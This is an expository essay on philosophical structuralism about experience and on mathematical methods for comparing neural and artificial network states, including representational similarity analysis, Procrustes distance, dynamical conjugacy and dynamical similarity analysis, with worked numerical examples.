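# Dynamics or static geometry as the test of whether two minds share a structure

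## Structures of experience and the geometry of internal states

Structuralism about experience is the view that an experience's relations to other experiences determine what it is like to have that experience. The usual example is colour. Orange is more similar to red and to yellow than red and yellow are to each other, so it lies between them. Almost anyone would accept this, but the structuralist also holds that such relations, taken together, settle what orange looks like, with no extra inner quality left to describe.

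Psychologists represent these relations as spaces. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes a colour cone in which hues are arranged in a circle by similarity (red, orange, yellow and so on), brightness increases along the vertical axis, and saturation increases with distance from a grey centre. Such spaces can be built from participants' reports of how similar pairs of colour patches seem. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) define the redness of red relationally, as more similar to the orangeness of orange than to the blueness of blue.

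Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, reserves the word "structuralist" for those who claim that every experience has a unique location in the structure. Using a space to describe experiences is not enough. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of a structure onto itself that preserves all its relations. In Kleiner's formal version, structuralism is true of a domain exactly when the only automorphism is the trivial one that leaves everything in place. Suppose there were just three colours, with orange exactly midway between red and yellow. Swapping red and yellow would preserve every distance, so we could not tell red from yellow by distance alone. If we added blue, nearer to red than to yellow, the swap would no longer preserve every distance. The thought experiment of colour inversion, in which two people use colour words alike while their experiences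 are systematically exchanged, relies on a symmetry of this sort. Kleiner points out that CIELAB, the closest available approximation to the space of experienced colours, is very uneven and may lack the symmetries that the thought experiment assumes.

If relations fix character, then whether one person's red is like another's depends on whether two structures match, and structuralists need a way to tell. They also want to compare experiences with brains. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a structure-preserving map links the two, so that the neural activity underlying red should be more similar to the activity for orange than to the activity for blue. Kleiner objects that researchers tend to assume such a map because it seems natural, and that the assumption still needs a justification. Even if such a map exists, two brains, or a brain and an artificial neural network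 (a web of simple units, each with a numerical level of activity), have different numbers of units and no agreed way to pair them. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that there is no shared coordinate system, and so nothing to correlate directly.

The usual way around the obstacle is to compare static geometry, meaning the distances and angles among a system's states, regardless of the order in which they occur. Newer methods compare how the states change. The two kinds of test can give different results, and a structuralist must then decide which one shows whether experiences are the same.

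### States, trajectories and rules

A ball rolling in a bowl illustrates the terms "state" and "state space". Predicting the ball's motion requires knowing both its position and its velocity, meaning its speed and direction. Position alone is not enough, because a ball at the bottom of the bowl may be moving left, moving right, or at rest. For motion along a single line, a complete state is therefore a pair of numbers, position p and velocity v. The state space is the plane of all such pairs, and each point in it is one complete state.

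A ball released from the side of the bowl rolls down, overshoots the bottom, climbs the far side to a slightly lower height, and comes back. Its trajectory is the path of states it follows over time. In the plane of p and v, this path spirals in towards the point (0, 0), where the ball lies still at the bottom. That point is an attractor, a state (or in other systems a set of states) towards which the system moves from nearby states.

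The transition rule is the law that determines which state follows from each state. For a shallow bowl with some friction it is roughly

dp/dt = v,  dv/dt = −kp − cv,

where k grows with the steepness of the bowl and c with the friction. In continuous time a rule like this is a vector field: it attaches an arrow to every point of the plane, showing which way and how fast the state would move from there. The rule covers more than any trajectory does. A film of one roll shows the arrows along one spiral, while the rule also covers starting points that nobody ever tried. Fill the bowl with honey, which raises c, and the ball creeps to the bottom without overshooting. The state space and the attractor are the same as before, and the ball may start from the same state, but the rule and the trajectory have changed.

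Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, apply the same picture to the brain, with a pendulum in place of the ball. For the brain, the state x is a list of the firing rates of all the recorded neurons. It changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where f reflects the circuit and u is outside input, like a finger nudging the pendulum. With a hundred neurons, the state space has a hundred dimensions.

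### Comparing two sets of states

Static comparison begins from points in such a space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the activity pattern that a stimulus evokes in a brain region as one point, and hold that the geometry of these points defines the nature of the representation. Take an invented network, A, with two units, and show it four colours. Blue produces the activity (0, 0), red (6, 0), orange (9, 0) and yellow (9, 4). The straight-line distance between each pair of points gives a representational dissimilarity matrix:

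| | Blue | Red | Orange | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue** | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9.8 |
| **Red** | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Orange** | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **Yellow** | 9.8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal of the distance matrix is zero because each state is at no distance from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so four states yield six distances. The description no longer includes the units. Orange is closer to red and to yellow than red and yellow are to each other, as the structuralist would want.

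Now take a network B with three units, in which blue produces (1, 0, 0), red (1, 6, 0), orange (1, 10, 0) and yellow (1, 10, 3). B's units need not correspond to A's. The distances are 6 for blue and red, 10 for blue and orange, 10.4 for blue and yellow, 4 for red and orange, 5 for red and yellow, and 3 for orange and yellow. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' lists of six distances. Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank from smallest to largest. A and B rank the pairs alike except that red–orange and orange–yellow are swapped. Two ranks therefore differ by one each, and the score is 1 − 6(1² + 1²)/(6 × 35), or about 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1.

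Procrustes distance keeps the points themselves and looks for the best way of laying one set over the other. Write the states of one system as the columns of a matrix X and the corresponding states of the other as the columns of Y. The distance, in the form that Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, give, is

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal C of ‖X − CY‖.

An orthogonal matrix C rotates or reflects the set of points without stretching it, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Suppose a copy of network A has its two units swapped, so that red gives (0, 6), orange (0, 9) and yellow (4, 9). Compared unit by unit, the copy differs from A by about 16.9. The reflection that exchanges the two axes lays one set of points exactly over the other, so the Procrustes distance is zero. If the systems have different numbers of units, as A and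 B do, the analyst must first bring them to a common dimension. Khaous and Wisniewski note that the definition does not specify how many dimensions to keep.

The scores differ in strictness. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), RSA counts two systems as similar when they rank pairs of points in the same order of dissimilarity, while Procrustes counts them as similar when a rotation and reflection maps one onto the other with little remaining difference. Doubling every activity in network A leaves its rank-based RSA score with the original at a perfect 1, but the formula above gives a distance of 14.6. Many analysts therefore centre and rescale the data first, and the version of the Procrustes distance in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) ignores shifts and overall size as well as rotations and reflections. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams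 cites a review that found well over 30 measures in use, though he adds that many of them reduce to a few underlying objects.

A high similarity score is weaker evidence than it looks, even about geometry, because it depends on which items are compared. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, simulated two systems that transform their inputs by very different known functions, one depending on the straight-line distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. With the same two functions, the geometries correlated strongly for a set of birds and bicycles but weakly for dogs and airplanes. Khaous and Wisniewski found a related problem in real data when they compared speech models by how well the models reproduce the acoustic arrangement of vowels. Changing which vowels were compared,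 while keeping their number constant, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. The advantage of trained models over simple acoustic features, which the comparison was meant to measure, was 0.0545. A claim that two systems share a geometry is therefore always a claim about a particular set of items. Structuralists make claims about the whole space of experiences, so a handful of colours gives them little evidence.

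### Shuffling time

RSA also ignores the order of the items, and a wider choice of items would not fix this. Suppose the columns of X and Y are successive moments, as in *NeuroLens* (2026), which applies RSA to the time bins within a trial, and that networks A and B both pass through their four states in the order blue, red, orange, yellow. Reordering the moments in both recordings to orange, blue, yellow, red would leave the RSA result unchanged. In A, however, the steps would go from lengths of 6, 3 and 4 to lengths of 9, 9.8 and 5, turning a fairly smooth path into a series of jumps almost twice as long overall.

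The RSA score is still 0.94. Shuffling reorders the rows and columns of each dissimilarity matrix, but red and orange are still 3 apart in A and 4 apart in B, and the distances for the other five pairs are also unchanged. The correlation is computed from the same six pairs of numbers, and their order does not affect it. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA depends only on the pairwise distances within each system.

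For Procrustes distance the argument takes one line. Let P be the matrix that reorders the columns. Then for every C,

‖XP − CYP‖ = ‖(X − CY)P‖ = ‖X − CY‖,

since moving columns about does not alter the sum of their squared entries. The best C is the same as before, and so is the distance. Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, write the squared distance as a sum over time points, which makes the result plain: the terms of a sum can come in any order.

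The shuffle has to be the same for both recordings, because reordering only one would pair A's red with B's yellow, say, and generally change the scores. Time labels therefore only pair the states of one system with those of the other, and any other set of labels would work as well. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* also allows each pattern to contain a whole stretch of activity, but this alone does not make the comparison sensitive to order. The straight-line distance between two such patterns is still computed by summing over moments, so applying the same shuffle inside every pattern leaves it unchanged. An analyst can make the comparison sensitive to order by computing features that depend on it, such as the energy in different frequency bands, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention as a possibility. The sensitivity then comes from the choice of features rather than the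 method of comparison.

How much this matters depends on what the columns stand for. Often they are stimuli, and the analyst has averaged each response over time before comparing them, as in the static measures of *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026). Two systems can then match perfectly even if one moves gradually from red through orange to yellow and the other jumps from red to yellow and then returns to orange. If the columns are moments, a Procrustes distance of zero guarantees that the recorded paths have the same shape and timing, but not that the systems follow the same transition rule. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues describe a construction by Galgali and colleagues in which three systems with different rules receive inputs tuned to make their average trajectories coincide, so the distance between those averages cannot distinguish the systems.

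Ostrow and colleagues class such cases as false positives for geometric measures. They propose dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which fits a linear model of how each system evolves and compares the fitted models. They are concerned with neural computation, which they think the dynamics carry out. It is less clear whether a structuralist about experience should also deny that two systems share a mental structure when they agree on every distance but move through their states differently, because the relations in the colour example, such as orange lying between red and yellow, are relations of similarity and do not depend on the order in which states occur.

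## What "the same dynamics" can mean

A structuralist who requires two minds to match in how they change, as well as in the similarities among their states, has to say what counts as matching change. Mathematicians define several relations for this, and two systems can satisfy one but not another. Choosing a relation means choosing which differences to ignore. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) advise researchers to decide which kind of sameness they are looking for before asking whether two systems are similar.

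### Trajectories, paths and speeds

Two systems share a timed trajectory when they occupy corresponding states at every moment. If x(t) and y(t) are their states at time t, the condition is x(t) = Qy(t) for all t, where Q is a single rotation or reflection that accounts for the systems' different axes. The condition ignores states that the run never reaches and the source of the motion. For example, a system could move from 1 to 0.9 by following the rule x → 0.9x with no outside input, or the rule x → 0.5x with an input of 0.4. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues make this point for linear systems in general, whose average state follows m(t) = A m(t−1) + b(t). The average path depends only on the sum of the system's own contribution, A m(t−1), and the input, b(t), so an observer cannot recover the two parts from the path.

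Orbital equivalence is a relation between rules, so it covers every starting state. Two rules dx/dt = f(x) and dx/dt = g(x) on the same state space are orbitally equivalent if

f(x) = μ(x)g(x)

for some smooth function μ that is positive everywhere. The arrows of the two vector fields then point the same way at every state and differ only in length. From any starting point both systems follow the same path, but at different speeds. Since μ can vary from place to place, one system may linger near red and hurry through green while the other does the reverse. Orbital equivalence discards speed, and with it every duration. A system that goes round a circle of hues once a minute is orbitally equivalent to one that takes an hour.

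### Relabelling the states

Conjugacy allows the two systems to have different state spaces. Let f be the rule that takes each state of one system to its successor, and g the corresponding rule for the other system. A conjugacy is a one-to-one relabelling h of states, continuous both ways, such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x,

or h∘f = g∘h for short. We can let the first system take a step and then translate its new state, or translate its old state and let the second system take a step, and we end up in the same place. In continuous time the equation has to hold for every interval, however short. Godara and colleagues regard conjugacy as the precise form of the idea that two systems perform the same computation, because it sets aside the coordinates and keeps the transition rule.

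In Godara and colleagues' definition, h can be any one-to-one matching. The lecture notes *Dynamical Systems and Chaos* also require h to be continuous. Without that requirement, a system whose states shrink towards 0 could count as having the same dynamics as one whose states grow without limit. For example, every state shrinks towards 0 under x → 0.5x, and every state except 0 grows without limit under x → 2x. Let h(x) = 1/x, with h(0) = 0. Then h(0.5x) = 2/x = 2h(x), so h satisfies the equation. But h is not continuous, because it sends states very close to 0 very far from 0.

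A conjugacy maps fixed points (states the rule leaves unchanged) to fixed points and attractors to attractors. It also maps cycles to cycles of the same period, so the one-minute and one-hour hue circles are not conjugate. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues note in *InputDSA* (2025) that the relation is not geometric, since h need not preserve distances or angles.

A looser relation, topological equivalence, does not require timing or coordinates to match. Two systems are topologically equivalent if a relabelling that is continuous both ways maps the paths of one onto the paths of the other and preserves their direction (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Equivalence of dynamical systems*). Kuznetsov (2023) notes in *Topological Equivalence, Bifurcations, and Structural Stability of Dynamical Systems* that this loses some information about time. Berger and Wynne (2026), in *On Lipschitz equivalence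 of finite-dimensional linear flows*, call conjugacy "much more restrictive" than equivalence.

Conjugacy also restricts dimension. No relabelling of the required kind exists between a whole hundred-dimensional space and a whole fifty-dimensional one, so a brain region and a network with different numbers of units can be conjugate only on some smaller set of states, such as an attractor. Semi-conjugacy relaxes this by letting h send several states of one system to a single state of the other, as long as h reaches every state of the other and the equation still holds. Any difference between the merged states is lost.

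### Four states on a square

Conjugacy and static geometry can both hold between two systems that still do not match. Take four states at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, numbered 1 to 4 in order round it. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart, and opposite corners are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Three systems (unrelated to the colour networks A and B) have these same four states and different rules:

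- A runs 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 1.
- B runs 1 → 3 → 2 → 4 → 1.
- C swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

Static measures give a perfect match for any two of them, because the states are the same points.

A and B are also conjugate. Let h exchange 2 and 3 and leave 1 and 4 alone. Then A's step 1 → 2 becomes 1 → 3, 2 → 3 becomes 3 → 2, 3 → 4 becomes 2 → 4, and 4 → 1 stays the same. These are the steps of B. (Continuity and smoothness add no condition on four separate points.) C is conjugate to neither, because two steps of C return every state to where it began, while A and B need four.

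The map h does not preserve distances. A's steps have lengths 1, 1, 1 and 1, and B's have lengths √2, 1, √2 and 1. Any conjugacy from A to B carries A's four steps onto B's, so it must send two steps of length 1 to diagonals. Four maps from A to B preserve the transitions and eight preserve the distances, but none preserves both. Pairing the states by number preserves all the distances but only one transition, 4 → 1. Pairing them by the conjugacy preserves all the transitions, but the correlation between the two lists of six distances drops from 1 to −0.5.

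A and B therefore have the same geometry and, in the sense of conjugacy, the same dynamics, but only under different pairings of their states. The claim that some map preserves distances and some map preserves transitions is weaker than the claim that one map preserves both. Suppose the corners are red, yellow, green and blue. A moves from each hue to a neighbouring one, while B jumps from red to green and from yellow to blue. The conjugacy above pairs A's yellow with B's green. A structuralist who identifies yellow by its similarities to the other hues cannot accept that pairing, and the pairing that preserves the similarities does not preserve the transitions.

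The stricter relation is a distance-preserving conjugacy, a single h that satisfies h∘f = g∘h and leaves every distance unchanged. If both similarity and succession belong to the structure that fixes the character of experience, structuralists should already require this relation. An automorphism in Kleiner's sense preserves all the relations of a structure at once, and a map between two structures ought to meet the same standard. A high RSA score and a close dynamical match between two networks therefore don't show that they share a structure that includes both similarity and succession, unless the same correspondence of states underlies both results.

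Transitions can also help a structuralist, because they remove symmetries. Eight maps of the square onto itself preserve all distances. Only the four rotations (counting the identity map, which moves nothing) also preserve A's transitions, since a reflection would reverse the direction of travel. Only the identity map and the map that exchanges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 preserve B's transitions. Kleiner's version of structuralism requires the identity map to be the only one left, and neither A nor B meets that requirement. But a mirror-image exchange of hues, which distances alone would permit, would show up in A as a reversal of the order in which the hues occur.

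### How fast a state fades

Consider next a state that is a single number, with 0 as rest. Under the rule x → 0.9x it loses a tenth of its size at each step, and under x → 0.5x it loses half. Starting from 1, the first rule takes 22 steps to bring the state below 0.1 and the second takes four. The two rules are nevertheless conjugate. Define

h(x) = sign(x)|x|^p, with p = ln 0.5/ln 0.9 ≈ 6.58,

where sign(x) is 1 for positive x, −1 for negative x and 0 for 0. The exponent makes 0.9^p equal to 0.5, so for positive x

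h(0.9x) = 0.9^p x^p = 0.5x^p = 0.5h(x),

and negative x works the same way. Both h and its inverse, which uses the exponent 1/p, are continuous.

It would be a mistake to think that the conjugacy speeds up the clock. The systems stay in step, so that 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the slow system correspond to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the fast one. What h changes is the scale of the states. Since conjugacy leaves that scale free, it does not settle how much of a state survives each step. (In continuous time the rules become dx/dt = −0.105x and dx/dt = −0.693x. These are orbitally equivalent as well, because one arrow is 6.58 times as long as the other at every state.)

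*Dynamical Systems and Chaos* proves that all rules x → λx with λ between 0 and 1 are conjugate to one another. Rules can be conjugate even when their decay takes different forms, as with x → x/2, x → x³ and x → x − x³ on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Starting from 0.5, three steps give 0.0625 under x → x/2, less than a hundred-millionth under x → x³, and about 0.29 under x → x − x³.

The same happens with the ball in the bowl. *Conjugate Phase Portraits of Linear Systems* (McSwiggen and Meyer, 2008) shows that any two linear systems of the same dimension are conjugate if all their states decay to rest. A ball that swings back and forth hundreds of times before it stops is thus conjugate to a ball that creeps down through honey. The paper gives an explicit relabelling for a spiral and a straight-line decay that shrink at the same rate. The relabelling rotates each circle of states around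 the rest point by an angle that grows without limit as the radius shrinks, which unwinds the spiral.

McSwiggen and Meyer then restrict how much h may distort the space. A Lipschitz conjugacy limits the factor by which h or its inverse can stretch distances within any bounded region. Such a map can still unwind a spiral but cannot change the rate of decay. A Hölder conjugacy allows more distortion, since a distance d may grow to some multiple of d^α, with α below 1. For decay rates of 1 and 2, the best possible α is 1/2, the ratio of the rates. For the rules x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x, it is 1/6.58, or about 0.15, by the same reasoning.

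In a smooth conjugacy, h and its inverse both have continuous derivatives, so the two systems must have the same rates at corresponding fixed points. If h carried x → 0.9x to x → 0.5x, differentiating h(0.9x) = 0.5h(x) at 0 would give 0.9h′(0) = 0.5h′(0). Then h′(0) would have to be 0, which is impossible because a map with a smooth inverse has nonzero slope everywhere. The power function is not a smooth conjugacy because its slope at 0 is zero.

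Smooth conjugacy still does not preserve similarity. One of McSwiggen and Meyer's examples has the form of the bowl equations with k = 6 and c = 5. A linear change of coordinates, which is as smooth as a map can be, turns it into two separate quantities that decay at rates 2 and 3. Their axes are at right angles, but the corresponding directions in the plane of position and velocity are about 172 degrees apart, nearly along one line. A theorist who cares about both decay rates and angles between states therefore needs a stricter condition than smooth conjugacy.

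Whether a theory of experience can ignore the rate of fading depends on what the distances between states represent. If they reflect only a choice of scale, then 0.9 and 0.5 may describe one process measured in two ways, much as we can measure a sound by its pressure or in decibels. In that case, conjugacy rightly treats the two descriptions as equivalent. Huang and colleagues give this view some support by pointing out that the geometry of neural states depends on which neurons the researcher samples.

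A structuralist about experience can hardly take that view, because the theory starts from similarity relations. Fleming and Shea (2024) hold that the distance between patterns of neural activity can account for how similar two experiences seem. In the slow system, the state 0.5 is nearer to 0.9 than to rest at 0. Under h, the states 0, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to 0, roughly 0.01 and 0.5, so the middle state is now almost at rest. If distance gives similarity, then an experience more like the strong one than like its absence corresponds to one that is barely distinguishable from absence. Conjugacy therefore fails to preserve even judgments of the form "more like this than like that", from which the colour spaces are built. A structuralist cannot treat conjugacy as sufficient for sameness, whatever they conclude about time. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*,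 avoid the difficulty by defining the structure of experience through both the topology and the geometry of a system's collective dynamics.

### Stretches of activity as points

An analyst can bring time into RSA and still compare distances by treating a whole trajectory segment, T moments long, as one point. The squared distance between two segments is the sum of the squared distances between their states at each moment, and the analyst does not have to work out the transition rule.

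This method separates A from B. In A, two-step segments are √2 apart if they start at neighbouring corners and 2 apart if they start at opposite corners. In B, two of the six distances are √2 and the other four are √3, so no pairing of segments could make them match A's. But the method cannot separate A from C, even though A is a four-step cycle and C is a pair of swaps. A's rule rotates the square by a quarter turn and C's rule reflects it, so both keep the distance between any two states the same from step to step. In both systems, the distance between two segments of any length T is therefore √T times the distance between their starting states.

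It also does poorly at distinguishing rates of fading. Two-step segments that start from x and y are about 1.35|x − y| apart under x → 0.9x and 1.12|x − y| apart under x → 0.5x. These distances differ only in overall scale, and the difference vanishes if the analyst rescales the data, as many do.

The remedy is to align the segments themselves, using the same rotation or reflection Q at every moment. For two-step segments, Q must map each pair (x, f(x)) to a pair (y, g(y)), so y = Qx and Qf(x) = g(Qx). The second equation is the condition for a conjugacy, and Q preserves distances, so this comparison tests for a distance-preserving conjugacy on the states in the recorded segments.

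Nejatbakhsh and colleagues have developed a measure along these lines for noisy systems, which they call causal optimal transport distance. Suppose the two fading rules receive random kicks at each step, with a variance of 0.19 for x → 0.9x and 0.75 for x → 0.5x. Both systems settle into fluctuations with mean 0 and variance 1, so at any single moment they are statistically the same. But the covariance between one moment and the next is 0.9 in the slow system and 0.5 in the fast one. The measure includes these covariances across time. It applies the same rotation of the state space at every moment, and it respects the order of the random fluctuations in time when it matches them between the two systems.

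To test the new distance, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues extended Galgali and colleagues' example of three systems with matching average trajectories. One system had two stable states, one had a line of stable states, and one had a single stable state. They tuned the noise as well as the inputs, so that the variability at each moment matched too. Neither Procrustes distance nor a measure based on variability at each moment could tell the three systems apart, but the new distance could. It uses only means and covariances, so it would still miss differences that appear only in higher-order statistics.

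### Topology without transitions

Neuroscientists also use the word "topological" for a way of comparing static sets of states, which can cause confusion here. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, start with the distance matrix of RSA. They set every distance below a lower threshold l to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold u to 1, and rescale those in between as (d − l)/(u − l). When the thresholds are close together, the result is little more than a graph of which states are neighbours. With l = 4 and u = 6, the invented colour networks, whose distances had a rank correlation of 0.94, have identical matrices. In each, red–orange and orange–yellow become 0, red–yellow becomes 0.5, and every distance from blue becomes 1.

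Lin and Kriegeskorte want a robust measure. They suspect that noise corrupts very small distances and that very large ones vary between individuals without affecting function. In brain scans and simulations, their version matched brain areas across people and layers across separately trained networks as well as ordinary RSA did.

None of this involves transitions. On the square, a threshold between 1 and √2 joins 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, so all three systems have the same ring as their neighbour graph. A travels round the ring, C goes back and forth along two of its sides, and B cuts across the middle twice. Topological conjugacy is a relation between transition rules, and "topological" refers to the continuity of h. A match between neighbour graphs is therefore no evidence of conjugacy, and A and C have matching graphs even though they are not conjugate.

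In the table, "yes" means the relation holds between the two systems. Orbital equivalence applies only in continuous time, so it has no entry for the square.

| Relation | What it discards | A and B | A and C | x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same timed trajectory | The rule at unvisited states; the source of the motion | No | No | No |
| Orbital equivalence | Speeds and durations | – | – | Yes, in continuous form |
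| Conjugacy | Distances, angles and rates of fading | Yes | No | Yes |
| Smooth conjugacy | Distances and angles | Yes | No | No |
| Distance-preserving conjugacy | Only the choice of axes and origin | No | No | No |
| Same distances between segments | The order of moments within segments | No | Yes | Only after rescaling |
| Same static geometry | All transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same neighbour graph | All transitions and most detail about distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

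## How dynamical similarity analysis works

The relations in the table hold between transition rules, but researchers usually have only recordings. Nobody can write down the rule of a brain region, and a trained network's rule, though fixed by its weights, is too complicated to compare by inspection. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) estimates a rule from each recording and then measures the distance between the two estimates. Ostrow and colleagues divide the method into four steps: sample time series from both systems, embed them in a higher-dimensional space, fit a linear model to each that predicts the next step, and compare the two models' matrices.

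The systems may have different numbers of units, and the recordings may differ in length, provided the samples are evenly spaced in time. Unlike RSA and Procrustes distance, the method does not require pairing the moments of one recording with those of the other. But the shuffle that leaves the static scores unchanged would ruin the fitted models, because they predict each moment from the one before it.

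Noise can help dynamical similarity analysis, because small random pushes move a system off its average path, and how it moves next gives information about the rule that governs it there. Ostrow and colleagues therefore keep the single trials, whereas analysts who use Procrustes distance usually average over repeated trials to remove noise.

### A linear description of a nonlinear rule

A rule is linear when the next state is the present state multiplied by one fixed matrix, x(t+1) = Ax(t). Linear rules are easy to fit and compare, but most networks behave in ways that no linear rule can produce. A network that holds a yes-or-no decision in memory needs two separate attractors, one for each answer, and a linear system cannot have exactly two.

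DSA gets round this with an idea that Bernard Koopman published in 1931, which is to follow measurements of the state instead of the state itself. A measurement θ assigns a number to every state. The Koopman operator U turns θ into a new measurement, the value that θ will have one step later:

(Uθ)(x) = θ(f(x)),

where f is the transition rule. This operator is linear even if f is not. If we add two measurements and wait a step, we get the same number as if we wait a step and then add them. The price is that a system has infinitely many possible measurements, so U acts on a space of infinite dimension.

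Sometimes a few measurements are enough. Take an invented system whose state is a pair of numbers (x, y), with the rule

x → 0.9x,  y → 0.5y + x².

The square makes the rule nonlinear, but we can treat x² as a third measurement. Since x shrinks to 0.9x, x² shrinks to 0.81x², and the next value of each of the three measurements is a weighted sum of their present values. A three-by-three matrix therefore describes the nonlinear system exactly over the whole state space, not just near a fixed point.

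For most rules, no finite list of measurements is enough to predict its own next values. Under x → x − x³, for example, predicting x requires x³, predicting x³ requires powers up to x⁹, and the list never ends. A finite matrix can then only approximate the Koopman operator. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard way to find such a matrix. The method is to record a finite list of measurements over time and fit the matrix A that best predicts the next values from the present ones. The accuracy of the approximation depends on which measurements are chosen.

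### Past values as extra measurements

With recorded activity, nobody knows in advance which squares or products to add. Ostrow and colleagues add past values instead. A delay embedding describes the system at time t by the longer vector

(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − pτ)),

where τ is the interval between measurements and p is the number of delays. The ball in the bowl shows why the past is informative. A camera that records only position misses the velocity, but two positions taken a moment apart reveal it.

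Floris Takens turned this into a theorem in 1981. Suppose a system's states form a smooth, bounded space of d dimensions, and its rule is smooth, reversible and free of noise and outside input. Then 2d + 1 successive readings of almost any smooth measurement are enough to identify the state. The map from states to lists of readings is one-to-one and smooth in both directions, so the lists follow a rule that is smoothly conjugate to the original. The exceptions include unlucky choices such as photographing a frictionless pendulum exactly once per swing, which would make it look motionless.

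The theorem explains how DSA can work when an experimenter records only some of the neurons. It does not guarantee success, since brains and trained networks usually have both noise and inputs. It also does not imply that the rule for the lists is linear. For linearity, DSA relies on Koopman's idea and on the assumption that enough past values make a nearly closed list of measurements.

A steady wave shows what delays do for the linear fit. Let a single measurement run through the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and then repeat. The value 0.5 is sometimes followed by −0.5 and sometimes by 1, so the present value alone cannot predict the next. The best linear fit without delays is s(t+1) = 0.5s(t), which describes a signal that loses half its size at every step and never oscillates. With one delay the fit is perfect:

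s(t+1) = s(t) − s(t−1).

### Fitting the matrix

With 250 neurons and ten measurements of each, a delay vector has 2,500 entries, and a matrix that predicts the next vector from the current one has more than six million. DSA therefore first uses a singular value decomposition to find the patterns across the delay vector that account for most of its variation, and keeps the strongest r of them, where r is called the rank. Each moment becomes a list v(t) of r numbers, one for the strength of each pattern, and ordinary regression finds the r-by-r matrix A for which v(t+1) ≈ Av(t). Both systems must use the same r so that their matrices are the same size.

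The decomposition also rescales the patterns so that they all vary equally, which statisticians call whitening. This removes much of the static geometry. If one system's states are a stretched or skewed copy of another's, and the recordings correspond, whitening leaves the two sets differing only by a rotation or reflection, as long as the analyst keeps every pattern. McSwiggen and Meyer's two descriptions of one decaying system, which disagree about the angle between its directions of decay, would get a DSA distance of zero. A structuralist who measures similarity by distances and angles therefore cannot treat a DSA distance of zero as evidence that similarities match.

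The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A describe what the fitted system does. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that A only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 loses a tenth of its size at each step, one with eigenvalue 1 persists, and one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe oscillation. Their size gives the growth or decay per step, and their angle in the complex plane gives the fraction of a cycle per step. For the wave above, the matrix acts on the pair (s(t), s(t−1)) and has rows (1, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are (1 ± i√3)/2. Their size is 1, so the wave neither grows nor fades. Their angles are ±60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle, so the wave repeats every six steps.

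### Comparing the matrices

The numbers in A depend on which patterns serve as axes, and there is no reason for two systems to share axes. As with Procrustes distance, the remedy is to look for the best rotation or reflection:

d(A₁, A₂) = min over orthogonal C of ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖.

C appears on both sides of A because A is a rule for updating states, not a set of states. Suppose a state x follows x(t+1) = Ax(t), and y = Cx gives its new coordinates. C⁻¹ converts y back to the old coordinates, A advances it one time step, and C converts the result to the new coordinates, so the rule for y is CAC⁻¹. This is the conjugacy equation from the previous section, with the relabelling h restricted to rotations and reflections.

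Multiplying on one side only would turn the arrows of a vector field but not their positions, which can change the dynamics completely. In continuous time, the system dx/dt = −x has the matrix −I, where I is the identity matrix. It is a sink, so every arrow points towards the origin. A half-turn of the plane is C = −I. Multiplying by C on the left alone gives C(−I) = I, the matrix of a source, where every arrow points away from the origin. Turning the positions as well gives C(−I)C⁻¹ = −I, which is the original sink.

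The distance is easy to compute by hand when one matrix is a multiple of the identity. Let A₁ be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, so that one pattern fades slowly and the other quickly, and let A₂ be 0.9 times the identity. Then CA₂C⁻¹ = A₂ for every C, so no search over C is needed. The difference A₁ − A₂ is diagonal with entries 0 and −0.4, so the distance is √(0² + 0.4²) = 0.4.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that d is a proper metric, meaning it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only when some rotation or reflection makes the matrices equal. In general no formula gives the best C, so they search for it by gradient descent, adjusting C in about 200 small steps that reduce the mismatch. Small steps cannot turn a rotation into a reflection, so the program searches each kind separately and keeps the lower score. Neither search is certain to find the true minimum,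 and a poor search makes two systems look more different than they are.

Many reported scores use an angular form of the distance, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the smallest angle between the two lists over all C. In the example above, the angle is about 0.28 radians. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* uses DSA to check models against simulated systems whose rules are known. It gives the range as 0 to π/2, while Ostrow and colleagues give 0 to π. The wider range is right in general, since the sink −I and the source +I are π apart. The benchmark recommends paying more attention to relative distances than to absolute ones.

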